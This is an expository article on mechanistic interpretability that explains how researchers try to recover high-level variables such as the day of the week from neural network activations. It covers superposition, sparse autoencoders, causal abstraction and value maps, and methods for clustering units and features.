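# Recovering high-level variables from neural network activations

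## Units, features and variables

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. The numbers that govern these steps are called parameters, and training adjusts them gradually until the outputs are good. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up every parameter and intermediate result. But the intermediate results are unlabeled, and a large network produces thousands of them at each step, so a complete list of them explains very little.

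Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the numbers a network computes internally to explain how it arrives at its outputs. Some of them look for variables, which are quantities that a person can state in a few words and that some group of these numbers seems to represent. One example is the day of the week that a sentence mentions. If the search succeeds, a short description using a few variables can replace one using thousands of numbers. Researchers disagree about how to tell when it has succeeded.

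### Layers, units and activations

A network computes in layers. In the simplest kind of network, each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by parameters, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each resulting number is the output of one neuron. *Unit* is a broader term for any single number computed inside the network, and a unit's value on a given input is its *activation*. A layer with 4,000 units yields 4,000 activations for each input. These are the coordinates of one point in a space with 4,000 dimensions, the layer's *activation space*.

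*Downstream* computation is everything that happens between a given unit and the output. A unit can affect what the network does only through it.

Most language models today are transformers, which add one complication. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as a sum:

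h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network of ordinary neurons that works on each token separately. Because every layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, an early layer's output can directly affect any later layer, and downstream computation can involve many parts of the network.

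### Feature, value, variable

Researchers might find a direction in a language model's activation space along which the activations have a large component whenever the text mentions Monday, as in "On Monday, she missed her train." That direction is a *feature*. It stands for one property, and its activation can be high, low or zero. "Day of the week" is a *variable*. It takes exactly one of seven possible *values*, such as "Monday", on every input in some stated set.

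A day-of-the-week variable always has a value, whereas an inactive Monday feature indicates only that the day is probably not Monday, which leaves six possibilities open. Monday and Tuesday features can also be active on the same input, even though the variable cannot take both values at once. Seven day features therefore amount to a variable only if exactly one of them is active on each input.

The literature often treats features and variables as the same thing. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) describes its field as an attempt to break networks down into "variables (features)". *Decomposing Activations into Features* (Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek, 2023) explicitly assumes that the variables in a network's computation correspond to directions in activation space, and that those directions are the features. Equating the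 two does little harm for a yes-or-no property, since one direction can represent both answers, but it matters for a property with seven values.

One variable may correspond to many features or to one, as the results of Engels and colleagues show. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector, possibly with several dimensions, to each input in some subset of all inputs. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A code for dog breeds that has one dimension per breed, with a one for the breed at hand and zeros elsewhere, is reducible by this test because the breeds never occur together, yet "breed of dog" is still a good variable. In layer 7 of GPT-2-small, an early language model, they found that the activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle in calendar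 order, and they treat this circle as a single two-dimensional feature.

A circle also includes points between Monday and Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the model's computation uses such points. They drew a closed curve through the average activations of the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B, then moved an activation along it in equal steps at an early layer. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They also tried sentences that hedge between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations mostly stayed along the line from the circle's centre to one of the two days, and moved towards the centre by 21–27% at an even split.

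The authors conclude that the model has seven discrete states, as a seven-valued variable would require. They are somewhat cautious because the output scores for the day names account for much of the staircase, though not all of it, and researchers do not yet know how reliably low sensitivity indicates a genuine state. The hedged sentences also mention two days, so "the day of the week" has no single value for them. Whoever proposes the variable must either exclude such sentences from the stated set or define the variable differently.

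### The comparison with a compiled program

Hänni and colleagues took their talk of variables from *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal essay of June 2022 by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Olah compares studying a trained network to reverse engineering a compiled program. A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and the variable names are usually lost. With only the instructions, a reverse engineer sees a long stretch of memory. She must first decide where one variable ends and the next begins, then work out what each one means from how the instructions use it. Olah matches the parts of a network to those of a program as follows.

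| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled instructions | Parameters |
| Processor that runs them | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable, or place in memory | Neuron, or direction in activation space |

The argument behind the table starts from the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with the size of the input, so nobody can understand a network by going through them one at a time. The same is true of ordinary software, but programmers can understand it because the code is a finite description of what happens on all inputs. To read the code, they need to know what its variables stand for, such as x and y in "y = x + 5". Similarly, a parameter fixes how one activation affects a later one, so its meaning depends on what those activations mean. Olah concludes that splitting activations into parts that people can understand separately is the central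 task of the field. He allows for exceptions, such as transformers that have attention but no MLPs, where researchers can describe all the operations in terms of inputs and outputs and skip the intermediate activations.

All this makes it reasonable to look for variables, but it does not prove that they exist. A compiled program's variables come from source code that a programmer wrote, whereas a trained network has no source code, and nothing guarantees that its activations divide into neat parts. Olah supposes that they do, and he admits that "feature" is hard to define. If any function of the input counts as a feature, a detector for "car or cat" is as good a feature as a detector for cars, and he wants a definition that separates the two. He suggests that features are the independent units into which a representation decomposes, or the things that would each get their own neuron if the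 network had enough neurons. He calls the first definition a bit fuzzy, and the second is too.

Another gap concerns structure. Programs hold lists, trees and pointers, but a plain sum of features has no order. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck perched on a capybara. Adding a duck vector to a capybara vector gives the same result whichever animal is on top. A network could avoid this by multiplying the two vectors by different matrices before adding them, so that "duck above" and "duck below" point in different directions. A researcher who catalogues directions would then find two entries for one concept. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as conjecture, but if they are right, getting from a catalogue of features to a set of variables takes more work than Olah's table suggests.

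### Why single neurons often fail

The easiest way to divide the activations into variables is to treat each neuron as one. Olah gives a reason to expect this to work in some places. Functions such as ReLU act on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special status, much as programs tend to keep one thing per byte when the processor works on bytes. This is called a privileged basis. The residual stream has none, since no operation there singles out one axis over another.

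Even where neurons do have this status, many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, so a high activation does not show which of the four is present. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a neuron is polysemantic only if it has large activations for two distinct concepts and changing those activations also changes the behaviour connected with each. Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), note that clean and polysemantic neurons often occur in the same layer, so a researcher who finds one clean neuron cannot assume that its neighbours are clean too.

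The converse problem is distributed coding. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes how a network can spread one feature over several neurons, each of which also takes part in other features. Someone who examines these neurons one by one will find only a weak, muddled trace of a property that the group encodes clearly.

### Directions, superposition and sparse autoencoders

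According to the *linear representation hypothesis*, a network encodes a property as a direction φ in activation space rather than as a single neuron. Projecting the activations onto φ should then measure how strongly the property is present, and adding φ to the activations should shift the network's behaviour to match. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version of the hypothesis, which covers only some concepts, but also a fair number of counterexamples to the strong version, which covers all of them.

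*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a layer encodes many more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This works if features are sparse, meaning that few are active on any one input.

In a small example, two units represent three properties, A, B and C, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only A is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their projections onto the three directions are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so only A has a nonzero reading. If A and B are both present, each reads 0.5, half its proper strength. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and all three readings are zero. The first unit changes with all three properties and the second with both B and C, so neither unit is a variable by itself.

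Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but other explanations are possible. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons appear even though there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train on recorded activations to separate the features. It converts each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector as a sum of learned directions weighted by those numbers. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and, to keep the list sparse, the total size of the numbers. Each entry in the list is a learned feature that researchers can study as a new unit.

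Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2023) tested an SAE on artificial data for which they had chosen the true directions, and the SAE recovered them closely, as Hänni and colleagues recount. In real models the true directions are unknown, and the early results were mixed. As Barez and colleagues point out, SAEs can also produce interpretable features where there is no superposition, so their success is weak evidence for the superposition hypothesis. The more practical limit for finding variables is that an SAE produces a long list of separate features, and nothing in its training indicates that seven of them, for example, are the days of the week.

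### Causal models and interventions

Saying that a network computes with some variable is a causal claim. A *causal model* consists of variables, the values each can take, and mechanisms. Each variable except the inputs has a mechanism, which is a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables.

Take questions of the form "What day comes b days after the day that is a days after D?" A two-step model of the answer has one variable in the middle, M:

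M = D + a

answer = M + b

Here the count starts again after Sunday. For D = Monday, a = 1 and b = 2, M is Tuesday and the answer is Thursday.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines an *intervention* as an operation on the mechanisms of a causal model. The simplest kind replaces the rule for a variable with a fixed value. Setting M to Saturday changes the answer to Monday, although D is still Monday and a is still 1. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which presents a general theory of how one causal model can describe another at a coarser level, also allows more complex operations.

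Behaviour alone cannot settle which model is right, so one has to intervene by changing something inside the network. A rival model might first add the two counts, T = a + b, and then compute the answer as D + T. It gives the same answer to every question, but it has no M, so it does not compute Tuesday on the way from Monday to Thursday.

Researchers can intervene on a neural network because it is a causal model. Its units are the variables, and the arithmetic of its layers provides the mechanisms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the network as the low-level model and the researcher's hypothesis as the high-level one. To intervene, a researcher stops the computation at some layer, overwrites certain activations, perhaps with those from a different input, and lets the rest of the computation run.

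Gupta and colleagues found by intervention that a model made almost no use of an activation's position on the circle of days when predicting the hour, although that position varied with the time of day. In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", early hours shifted the activation slightly towards the previous day and late hours towards the next. The shifts were systematic, but at most about 6 degrees, where neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart. Observing these shifts could suggest that the circle stores the time of day. To test this, Gupta and colleagues gave the model sentences that break off just before an hour and pushed the activation along the circle, up to halfway to the next day. The predicted hour moved by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction off the circle, taken from the difference between late and early sentences, moved it by one to two hours.

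A researcher who believes that a network computes M therefore has three tasks. First, she has to find the group of units or directions that carries M and work out how their activations correspond to values such as Tuesday or Saturday. Second, she has to test the group by changing its activations and checking whether the network's answer changes as the two-step model predicts. Third, she has to justify calling the group a representation of M, because it might pass the test for reasons that have little to do with how the network normally reaches its answer.

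## When a group of units has exactly one value per input

To find a variable in a network, a researcher assigns a group of units, called a cell, to the variable and decides how the cell's activations translate into values. Every input in the stated set should then have exactly one value. Some ways of translating activations into values always meet this requirement, so it is a less strict test than it may sound.

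### A network that compares two pairs

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) work through a network small enough to check by hand. They chose its weights for the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to study abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The task presents two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if the objects are identical in both pairs or different in both pairs, and "no" otherwise. For example, the answer is "yes" for a pair of circles and a pair of squares, but "no" if the second pair is a star and a triangle.

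The network has four inputs, x1 to x4, each of which is 0 or 1. The first pair is x1 and x2, and the second is x3 and x4. The first layer has four units:

H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

H3 = ReLU(x3 − x4)

H4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)

H1 is 1 when x1 is larger than x2, and 0 otherwise. If H1 is 0, the inputs may be equal or x2 may be larger, so we also need H2 to tell whether they are equal. A *state* of a cell is the list of its activations on some input, and the cell {H1, H2} has three states.

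| Inputs (x1, x2) | State (H1, H2) | Reading with three values | Reading with two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | equal | same |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | equal | same |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | first larger | different |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | second larger | different |

The state (1, 1) never occurs, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive.

Geiger and colleagues use the two-valued reading. Their rule checks whether H1 equals H2, which is true only in the state (0, 0). But the first layer fits the three-valued reading just as well, so choosing between the two readings requires checking whether later units respond the same way to (1, 0) and (0, 1).

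### Cells, values and classes of inputs

Proposing a variable involves three groupings. Units form cells, the states of a cell form values, and inputs form classes that share a value. One formula connects them:

v(x) = t(h(x))

Here x is an input, h(x) is the state of the cell on that input, and t is the value map. On the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the state of {H1, H2} is (1, 0), which the two-valued map turns into "different". The two-valued map divides the network's 16 possible inputs into two classes of eight, and the three-valued map divides them into one class of eight and two of four.

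The cell and the map together determine the classes, but a researcher can also start from the classes, for example with the question "is x1 equal to x2?", and build a map to match. *Causal Abstraction* describes running the network on each input, recording the cell's state, and assigning to that state the value that the high-level model has on the same input. This fails if two inputs produce the same state but need different values. For example, {H1, H2} cannot represent the answer to "are x1 and x2 both 1?", because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) have different answers but both produce the state (0, 0). No value map can fix this, because a map can give several states the same value but must give each state only one.

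In the same work, an alignment's cells must not overlap, each variable of the high-level model needs a cell with at least one unit, and each value needs at least one state. Units that belong to no variable go into a leftover cell. The value map may be partial, so some states may have no value. For {H1, H2}, the procedure gives no value to (1, 1) because no input produces it, whereas the rule "H1 equals H2" would give it the value "same". The two maps agree on every input, and also when a researcher replaces the activations of the whole cell with those from another input.

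### Merging units and merging their values

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) separates two steps that are easy to confuse. The first is clustering variables, which here means grouping units into cells. The second is clustering the values those variables take jointly, which here means grouping states into values.

Their example is a study of restaurant food and body weight. The data record the carbohydrates C, fat F and protein P in each dish, and a food scientist suspects that only the calories matter. She first puts C, F and P into one cluster. At this point she has a single variable, but its values are still triples of numbers. She then treats two triples as the same value whenever they have the same number of calories, Z:

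Z = 4C + 9F + 4P

The triples (5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both give Z = 20, so a dish with 5 units of carbohydrate and one with 5 units of protein now count as equal. Some questions, such as "What if C were 5?", also can't be translated into calories, because Z depends on fat and protein as well.

Putting the network's H1 and H2 into one cell gives a variable with three values, one for each state. Merging (1, 0) with (0, 1) then leaves two values, "same" and "different". *Causal Abstraction* proves that any alignment can be built this way, by dropping the units that play no part, merging the rest into cells, and merging the states of each cell into values.

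Even when the first step is settled, the second leaves a choice. In another of Xia and Bareinboim's examples, patients take a drug in two doses. Each dose is either taken or not, so the pair has four states. The treatment counts as complete only with both doses, so the researchers merge the other three states into "untreated". Two on/off units in a network could have the same four states, but nothing about the units themselves would give a reason to choose this merger over one that puts the two states with exactly one unit on in a separate class.

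Dropping variables can also make a model mislead about causes, even when the remaining variables are well defined. In the drug example, every patient has exactly one value of "treatment", but wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses, and the drug helps only patients from wealthy backgrounds. The researchers' simplified model leaves out wealth and keeps only treatment and recovery. It matches every probability in the observed data, including a recovery rate of about 85% among patients who took both doses. But it also predicts a recovery rate of about 85% if everyone had to take both doses, when the true figure is 50%.

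Xia and Bareinboim also require that no causal path leave a cell and return to it. A cell consisting of H1 and the output unit would break this rule, because H1 affects the output through second-layer units outside the cell. The cell's variable would then be both a cause and an effect of whatever those units stand for. In a deep network, the rule limits which units from different layers can share a cell.

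### Why every complete value map passes

Suppose that t assigns exactly one value to every state the cell can reach. On any input x, the network puts the cell in one state, h(x), so x has exactly one value. The variable is therefore exclusive and exhaustive by construction. This argument assumes nothing about the network except that it produces one state per input, so it also holds for a network with random weights.

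The three states of {H1, H2} allow five such variables. One is constant, one gives each state its own value, and the other three separate one state from the other two. Those three represent whether the inputs are equal, whether the first is larger, and whether the second is larger. The number of variables grows quickly with more units. If ten on/off units can reach all 1,024 of their states, there are 2^1023 − 1 ways to divide the states into two groups, a number with 308 digits. Each division gives an exclusive and exhaustive variable, but hardly any of these variables could interest anyone.

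If t is partial, the variable may not be exhaustive, because the cell may reach a state that has no value. The variable still cannot have two values for one input.

The two conditions become informative when the researcher has to fix the values before looking at which states occur. Researchers usually let each unit stand for one value. For example, one might propose that H1 firing means "first larger" and H2 firing means "second larger", where a unit *fires* if its activation is above some threshold. If both fired on the same input, they would indicate two values, and if neither fired, the input would have no value, so a network can violate either condition. This one violates exhaustiveness, because neither unit fires when x1 equals x2. Counting the state where neither fires as a third value, "equal", makes the proposal exhaustive and leads back to the three-valued reading.

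Engineers often build such codes deliberately, like the one for dog breeds with one dimension per breed. They call them *one-hot* because exactly one unit is on at a time. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) notes that these codes get long and wasteful when there are many categories. We therefore have little reason to expect a trained network to store every variable this way.

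### Counting how many units fire

For on/off units, two shares measure how far a cell is from a one-hot code over a stated set of inputs:

overlap = share of inputs on which two or more units in the cell fire

silence = share of inputs on which no unit in the cell fires

Overlap and silence are both zero for a one-hot code. Overlap measures failures of exclusiveness, where an input has more than one value. Silence measures failures of exhaustiveness, where an input has no value, unless silence itself counts as a value. The counts below cover the 16 inputs of the example network.

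| Cell | Two or more fire | None fires | Exactly one fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| {H1, H2} | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| {H1, H3} | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| {H1, H2, H3, H4} | 4 | 4 | 8 |

H1 and H3 compare different pairs and are unrelated, yet they overlap on only one input in 16. Units that fire rarely will seldom overlap, whether or not they belong to the same group. Two unrelated units that each fire on 1% of inputs overlap by chance on about 0.01% of them, which looks like near-perfect exclusiveness. However, both are silent on about 98% of inputs, so checking the share of silent inputs along with the share of overlapping ones gives some protection. It also helps to compare the overlap with the amount expected by chance.

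A high overlap does not rule out a variable either. A network could number the days of the week from 1 to 7 and write the number in binary with three on/off units, so that Wednesday is 011 and Sunday is 111. Two or more units would fire on four of the seven days, but each day would still have its own pattern. The shares test only whether each value is represented by a single unit firing, and a cell can carry a variable without meeting that condition.

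Low overlap among an SAE's features is harder to interpret, because the SAE's training may have produced it. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studies an idealised SAE trained with the usual two penalties and proves that in an optimal solution no feature fires only on inputs where some other feature also fires. Since every labrador is a dog, an optimal SAE cannot have both a labrador feature and a feature that fires on all dogs. It either replaces "dog" with a feature for each breed or stops the dog feature from firing on labradors, so that this feature really means "a dog of some other kind". Other researchers have found this in practice, with a "starts with S" feature that does not fire on the word "short". The resulting features are mutually exclusive, even if the network itself stores "dog" and "labrador" as two properties that occur together.

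If the SAE is wide enough, training can produce an almost perfect one-hot code with no useful content. When two features fire on the same input, a single feature pointing at that input could reconstruct it equally well with less total activation, and so with a lower penalty. Dorrell shows that with unlimited width, one optimal solution therefore has a separate feature for every data point, which makes the features a list of the training data. Exactly one feature fires on each point, or none if the point is close enough to the SAE's constant offset, so the overlap is zero.

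Dorrell derives these results for an ideal that real SAEs only approximate. But he found no violations of his condition among 14 million pairs of features in an SAE trained on GPT-2-small, so real SAEs can come close enough to the ideal for the worry to apply.

### Silence and thresholds

Whether a cell has exactly one value per input can depend on whether silence counts as a value. In the example network, it is easy to decide how to treat silence, because H1 and H2 are both silent exactly when the inputs are equal. For seven day-of-the-week features in a language model, silence might mean that the text mentions no day, or that it mentions Thursday but the Thursday feature did not activate. In the second case, a value called "no day" would include some texts that mention Thursday, which we could discover only by looking at the inputs on which all seven features are silent.

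SAEs give another reason to treat a feature's silence as informative. Dorrell shows that when the data vary along a single line and more than half sit at one end, one feature is enough, and it is silent on that majority. A yes-or-no property meets this condition unless its answers are evenly split, so an ideal SAE with a small penalty will represent it with one feature that fires for the rarer answer and is silent for the more common one. If silence counts as a failure, this feature fails on most inputs, even though it carries the property without error.

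The threshold also affects the count. This isn't a problem in the example network, where activations are 0 or 1. Suppose instead that x1 and x2 could be any numbers between 0 and 1, chosen independently and uniformly. Exact ties would practically never occur, so with a threshold of zero, exactly one of H1 and H2 would fire on nearly every input. With a threshold of 0.1, neither would fire when x1 and x2 were within 0.1 of each other, which is 19% of the time. Raising the thresholds may lower the share of inputs on which more than one unit fires and raise the share on which none does, but never the reverse, so a researcher should report both shares for several thresholds.

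Whether an SAE feature counts as firing depends partly on the SAE's design. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the usual penalty favours smaller activations even when the same features fire, so the penalty can cause a feature to fall below a threshold. TopK SAEs keep only a fixed number of the largest activations on each input and set the rest to zero. Whether the Monday feature fires then depends on all the other features, and it might be set to zero in a sentence that strongly activates many of them. Its failure to fire would therefore be weak evidence that the sentence does not mention Monday.

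### Signed and continuous quantities

H1 and H2 can also be read as one number. H1 is the positive part of x1 − x2 and H2 is the positive part of x2 − x1, so H1 − H2 equals x1 − x2. A value map that returns this difference gives every input exactly one value without a threshold. On this reading, the two units never fire together only because a number cannot be both positive and negative.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) reports similar pairs in language models. It studies SAE features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Many of these features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, so each pair covers a single line in activation space. Features that fire more often are more likely to have such a partner.

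The line and its division into two features probably have different origins. Sun and colleagues removed the directions of the frequently firing features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no frequently firing features, which suggests the original ones reflected something in the model. The division seems to come from the SAE. Most SAEs allow only positive activations, and Dorrell shows that such an SAE needs two opposite features to represent a quantity spread out on both sides of its median. He also cites evidence that the pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations. Someone who counted firings would therefore report two mutually exclusive values when the model has one signed quantity.

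Some of these directions track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or text. To find them, Sun and colleagues measured the component of the activations along each direction, whether or not the feature fired. They suspected that the direction carries the position even below the SAE's threshold. If so, a variable with only the values "fires" and "silent" would represent position poorly.

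A continuous quantity can still yield a discrete variable. *Causal Abstraction* uses the same two ReLU units in a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. The value map merges the cell's infinitely many states into two values, "first larger" when x1 is at least as large as x2, which is exactly when H2 outputs zero, and "second larger" otherwise. Ties count as "first larger", which is harmless because either number is then the right answer. The same merger would fail in the equality task, where the network has to distinguish a tie from x1 being larger.

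### The choice of input set

All of these claims are relative to a stated set of inputs. If the set contains only inputs with x1 ≠ x2, exactly one of H1 and H2 fires on each input, and the cell is a perfect one-hot code for "which is larger?". If the inputs with x1 = x2 are added, both units are silent on half of the set. A researcher can often make a proposal look better by leaving out inputs that don't fit it, so she should choose the set before she measures anything.

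Relations between features can also change from one kind of text to another, so the overlap between two features in one collection of text is a poor guide to their overlap in another. Dorrell took an SAE trained on English web text and ran it on French Wikipedia. A feature that responds to French loan words in English fired widely there, including every time a grammatical feature for words like "as" fired. On the training text, the grammatical feature sometimes fired without the loan-word feature.

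The values may change meaning even when the firing pattern is stable. In some of the opposite pairs that Sun and colleagues examined, the active member switches when the topic of the text changes. One pair seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model's activations towards one member or the other and asked a language model which passages the resulting text resembled. This judge could not decide in 4% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. The researchers suggest that the direction tracks the current topic within a text, though they cannot exclude some general meaning that nobody has recognised. If they are right, the distinction between casinos and buyers is a variable only for inputs from that one text.

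How a value map extends to new inputs depends on its form. If x1 and x2 can also be 2, the cell {H1, H2} reaches new states such as (2, 0). A table of only the old states has no value for them, whereas the rule "H1 equals H2" correctly maps them to "different". Geiger and colleagues make a similar point about a child who solves the equality task with shapes and faces. If she really judges sameness, she should also succeed with arrows that point up or down, provided she can tell them apart. If she fails, she represents, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

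## Grouping units by when they are active

Geiger and colleagues could assign H1 and H2 to one cell because they had chosen the equality network's weights themselves. Nobody knows the cells of a trained network in advance. One way to look for them is to record the activations on many inputs and have an algorithm group the units using only these recordings and no hypothesis about the task.

Grouping units that are active on the same inputs works badly for recovering variables, because units that stand for different values of one variable are active on different inputs. Over the 16 inputs of the equality network, the correlation is −0.33 between H1 and H2, and 0 between H1 and H3, which compare different pairs. An algorithm that groups units by similar activity would therefore join H1 to H3 before joining it to H2.

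Statistical dependence of any kind is a better guide. *Mutual information* measures how much knowing one quantity reduces our uncertainty about another. It is 0.12 bits for H1 and H2, because they never fire together, and zero for H1 and H3. An algorithm that grouped dependent units would find the right cells, {H1, H2} and {H3, H4}, at least on inputs where the two pairs vary independently.

### Groups of neurons

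*TreeView* (Thiagarajan, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt to group neurons by their activity. It recorded a layer's activations over the whole training set and clustered the neurons whose activations had similar distributions. It then clustered the inputs separately for each group of neurons, so every input received exactly one label per group, as in any complete value map.

The researchers then trained a decision tree to predict the category of an input from its labels. On 2,310 small image patches in seven categories, such as sky and grass, the network was 96% accurate and the tree was 94% accurate. The labels therefore keep most of the information about the category, but this doesn't show that the network computes with them.

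Similar distributions are a weak basis for grouping units. In the equality network, all four first-layer units are 1 on four inputs and 0 on the other twelve, so their distributions are identical and the method would put them all in one group. Comparing the units input by input would bring back the problem with correlation. The method also groups whole neurons, so all the meanings of a polysemantic neuron end up in the same group.

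Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, let a neuron take part in several groups. They start from a table A of MLP activations, with one row per neuron and one column per token of a long text, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted combination of neurons. Each column of Y gives the amounts of the features that add up to the activations on one token. The weights in Z can be negative but the amounts in Y cannot, so the method describes each token only by adding features. The algorithm starts from random numbers and updates Z and Y in turn to reduce the squared error. It keeps only the largest weights in each column of Z, so each feature involves few neurons. The researcher chooses the number of features, which was between 100 and 400 in these experiments.

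Y shows which tokens each feature is strong on, so a reader can guess the feature's meaning from those tokens. Shafran and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature from such tokens, then write five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. In the layers they report for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, more than 75% of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones. This test is fairly easy to pass, but public SAEs did about equally well on it, and SAEs trained on the same small dataset with the same number of features did worse.

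The most important finding for variables is that related features share neurons. The features for the different weekdays share a core set of neurons, and each also has neurons of its own. If neurons 1 and 2 are active for Monday and neurons 1 and 3 for Tuesday, then neuron 1 indicates that there is a day, and neurons 2 and 3 indicate which day it is. Applying the factorisation again to the features also produced broader ones, such as a programming feature that combines JavaScript and Python.

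This structure suggests a variable and its values, but the researcher still has to turn it into an alignment. The cells of an alignment must not overlap, so she would have to put all three neurons into one cell and build a value map for it. She would also have to check that the values are mutually exclusive, because the factorisation allows the Monday and Tuesday features to both have positive amounts on the same token.

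### Clusters of SAE features

An SAE gives every feature a direction, and researchers can group features whose directions are similar even if the features never fire together. Engels and colleagues did this to search for multi-dimensional features. They measured the cosine similarity between every pair of directions, linked the pairs above a threshold, and treated each connected set as a cluster. They also used spectral clustering, which divides the features into a preset number of clusters.

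They expect this to work because of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the network stores the day of the week as a point on a circle. An SAE could rebuild every point from two directions that span the plane of the circle, but both features would usually have to fire. It can lower the penalty by learning many directions around the circle, so that one feature is enough for each point. Neighbouring directions are similar, so they are linked. If the seven days are equally spaced on an exact circle, the cosine is 0.62 for neighbouring days and −0.90 for days three steps apart. With a threshold of 0.5, Monday would have no direct link to Thursday, but the links through Tuesday and Wednesday would still put them in the same cluster.

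The method fails if, for example, a network stores seven values along seven directions at right angles to each other. Every cosine is then zero, so no links form and each value becomes its own cluster.

For each cluster, Engels and colleagues ran the SAE on recorded activations with all features outside the cluster switched off, and dropped the inputs on which none of the cluster's features fired. They then measured two properties of the resulting cloud of points.

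The *separability index* measures whether the cloud splits into independent parts. It is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates across all rotations of the cloud. For the latitude and longitude of places, the index might be near zero, if knowing one tells us little about the other. For a circle, the mutual information stays high under every rotation, because one coordinate always narrows the other down to two possible values.

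The *mixture index* tests whether the cloud consists of parts that are never active together. It is the largest share of points that fit into a thin, straight band. In a one-hot code with seven equally common values, a band can hold 86% of the points, because the coordinate for one value is zero for the other six. For seven days spaced evenly around a circle, the share is only 29%, because no straight line passes through more than two corners of a regular heptagon.

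The best candidates for a genuinely multi-dimensional feature have a high separability index and a low mixture index. Engels and colleagues therefore ranked the clusters by this score:

score = (1 − mixture index) × separability index

They computed both indices on two-dimensional slices of each cloud and averaged them. Among 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 features, the clusters for days of the week, months of the year and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Each of the three forms a circle in calendar order. Features from Mistral 7B, a larger model, also form circles for days and months. The circles usually appear in the directions of second- and third-greatest variation. The direction of greatest variation tracks intensity, which sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

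The researchers had already found the three clusters by eye, which weakens the ranking as evidence. Combining the two indices differently moved the months cluster from 28th place to 105th. The researchers also don't know why they found so few interpretable clusters. Other clusters might have meanings that nobody has recognised or more than two important dimensions, or the clustering might have missed some interpretable groups. The indices describe only the shape of the activations, and testing whether a network computes with the circles requires interventions.

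The mixture index also counts against one-hot codes, such as the one for dog breeds. In that code, the typical activations for the breeds are the corners of a *simplex*, the simplest kind of polytope (a flat-sided shape with corners). A simplex is a triangle for three breeds and a tetrahedron for four. A simplex for seven values needs six dimensions, and its corners are all equally far apart. The seven days of the week also lie near the corners of a polytope, a heptagon, which needs only two dimensions and preserves their order. Both shapes can represent a variable with seven values, but the ranking places the heptagon above the simplex.

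### Nearest neighbours in subspaces

The method in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) assumes that features come in groups, with at most one feature active at a time in each group, and that features from different groups are independent. For example, features for the identity of the previous token would form a group, because that token cannot be both "the" and "a". All the features in a group may be inactive at once.

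Features that never occur together can share a few dimensions without interfering. Features from different groups often occur together, so keeping them at right angles avoids interference. If a network does this, each group should have its own subspace, with superposition only inside it. Huang and Hahn tested this in a small network that had to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and each group was inactive on a quarter of the inputs. After training, every feature was at right angles to all the features in the other group, and each group took up five dimensions.

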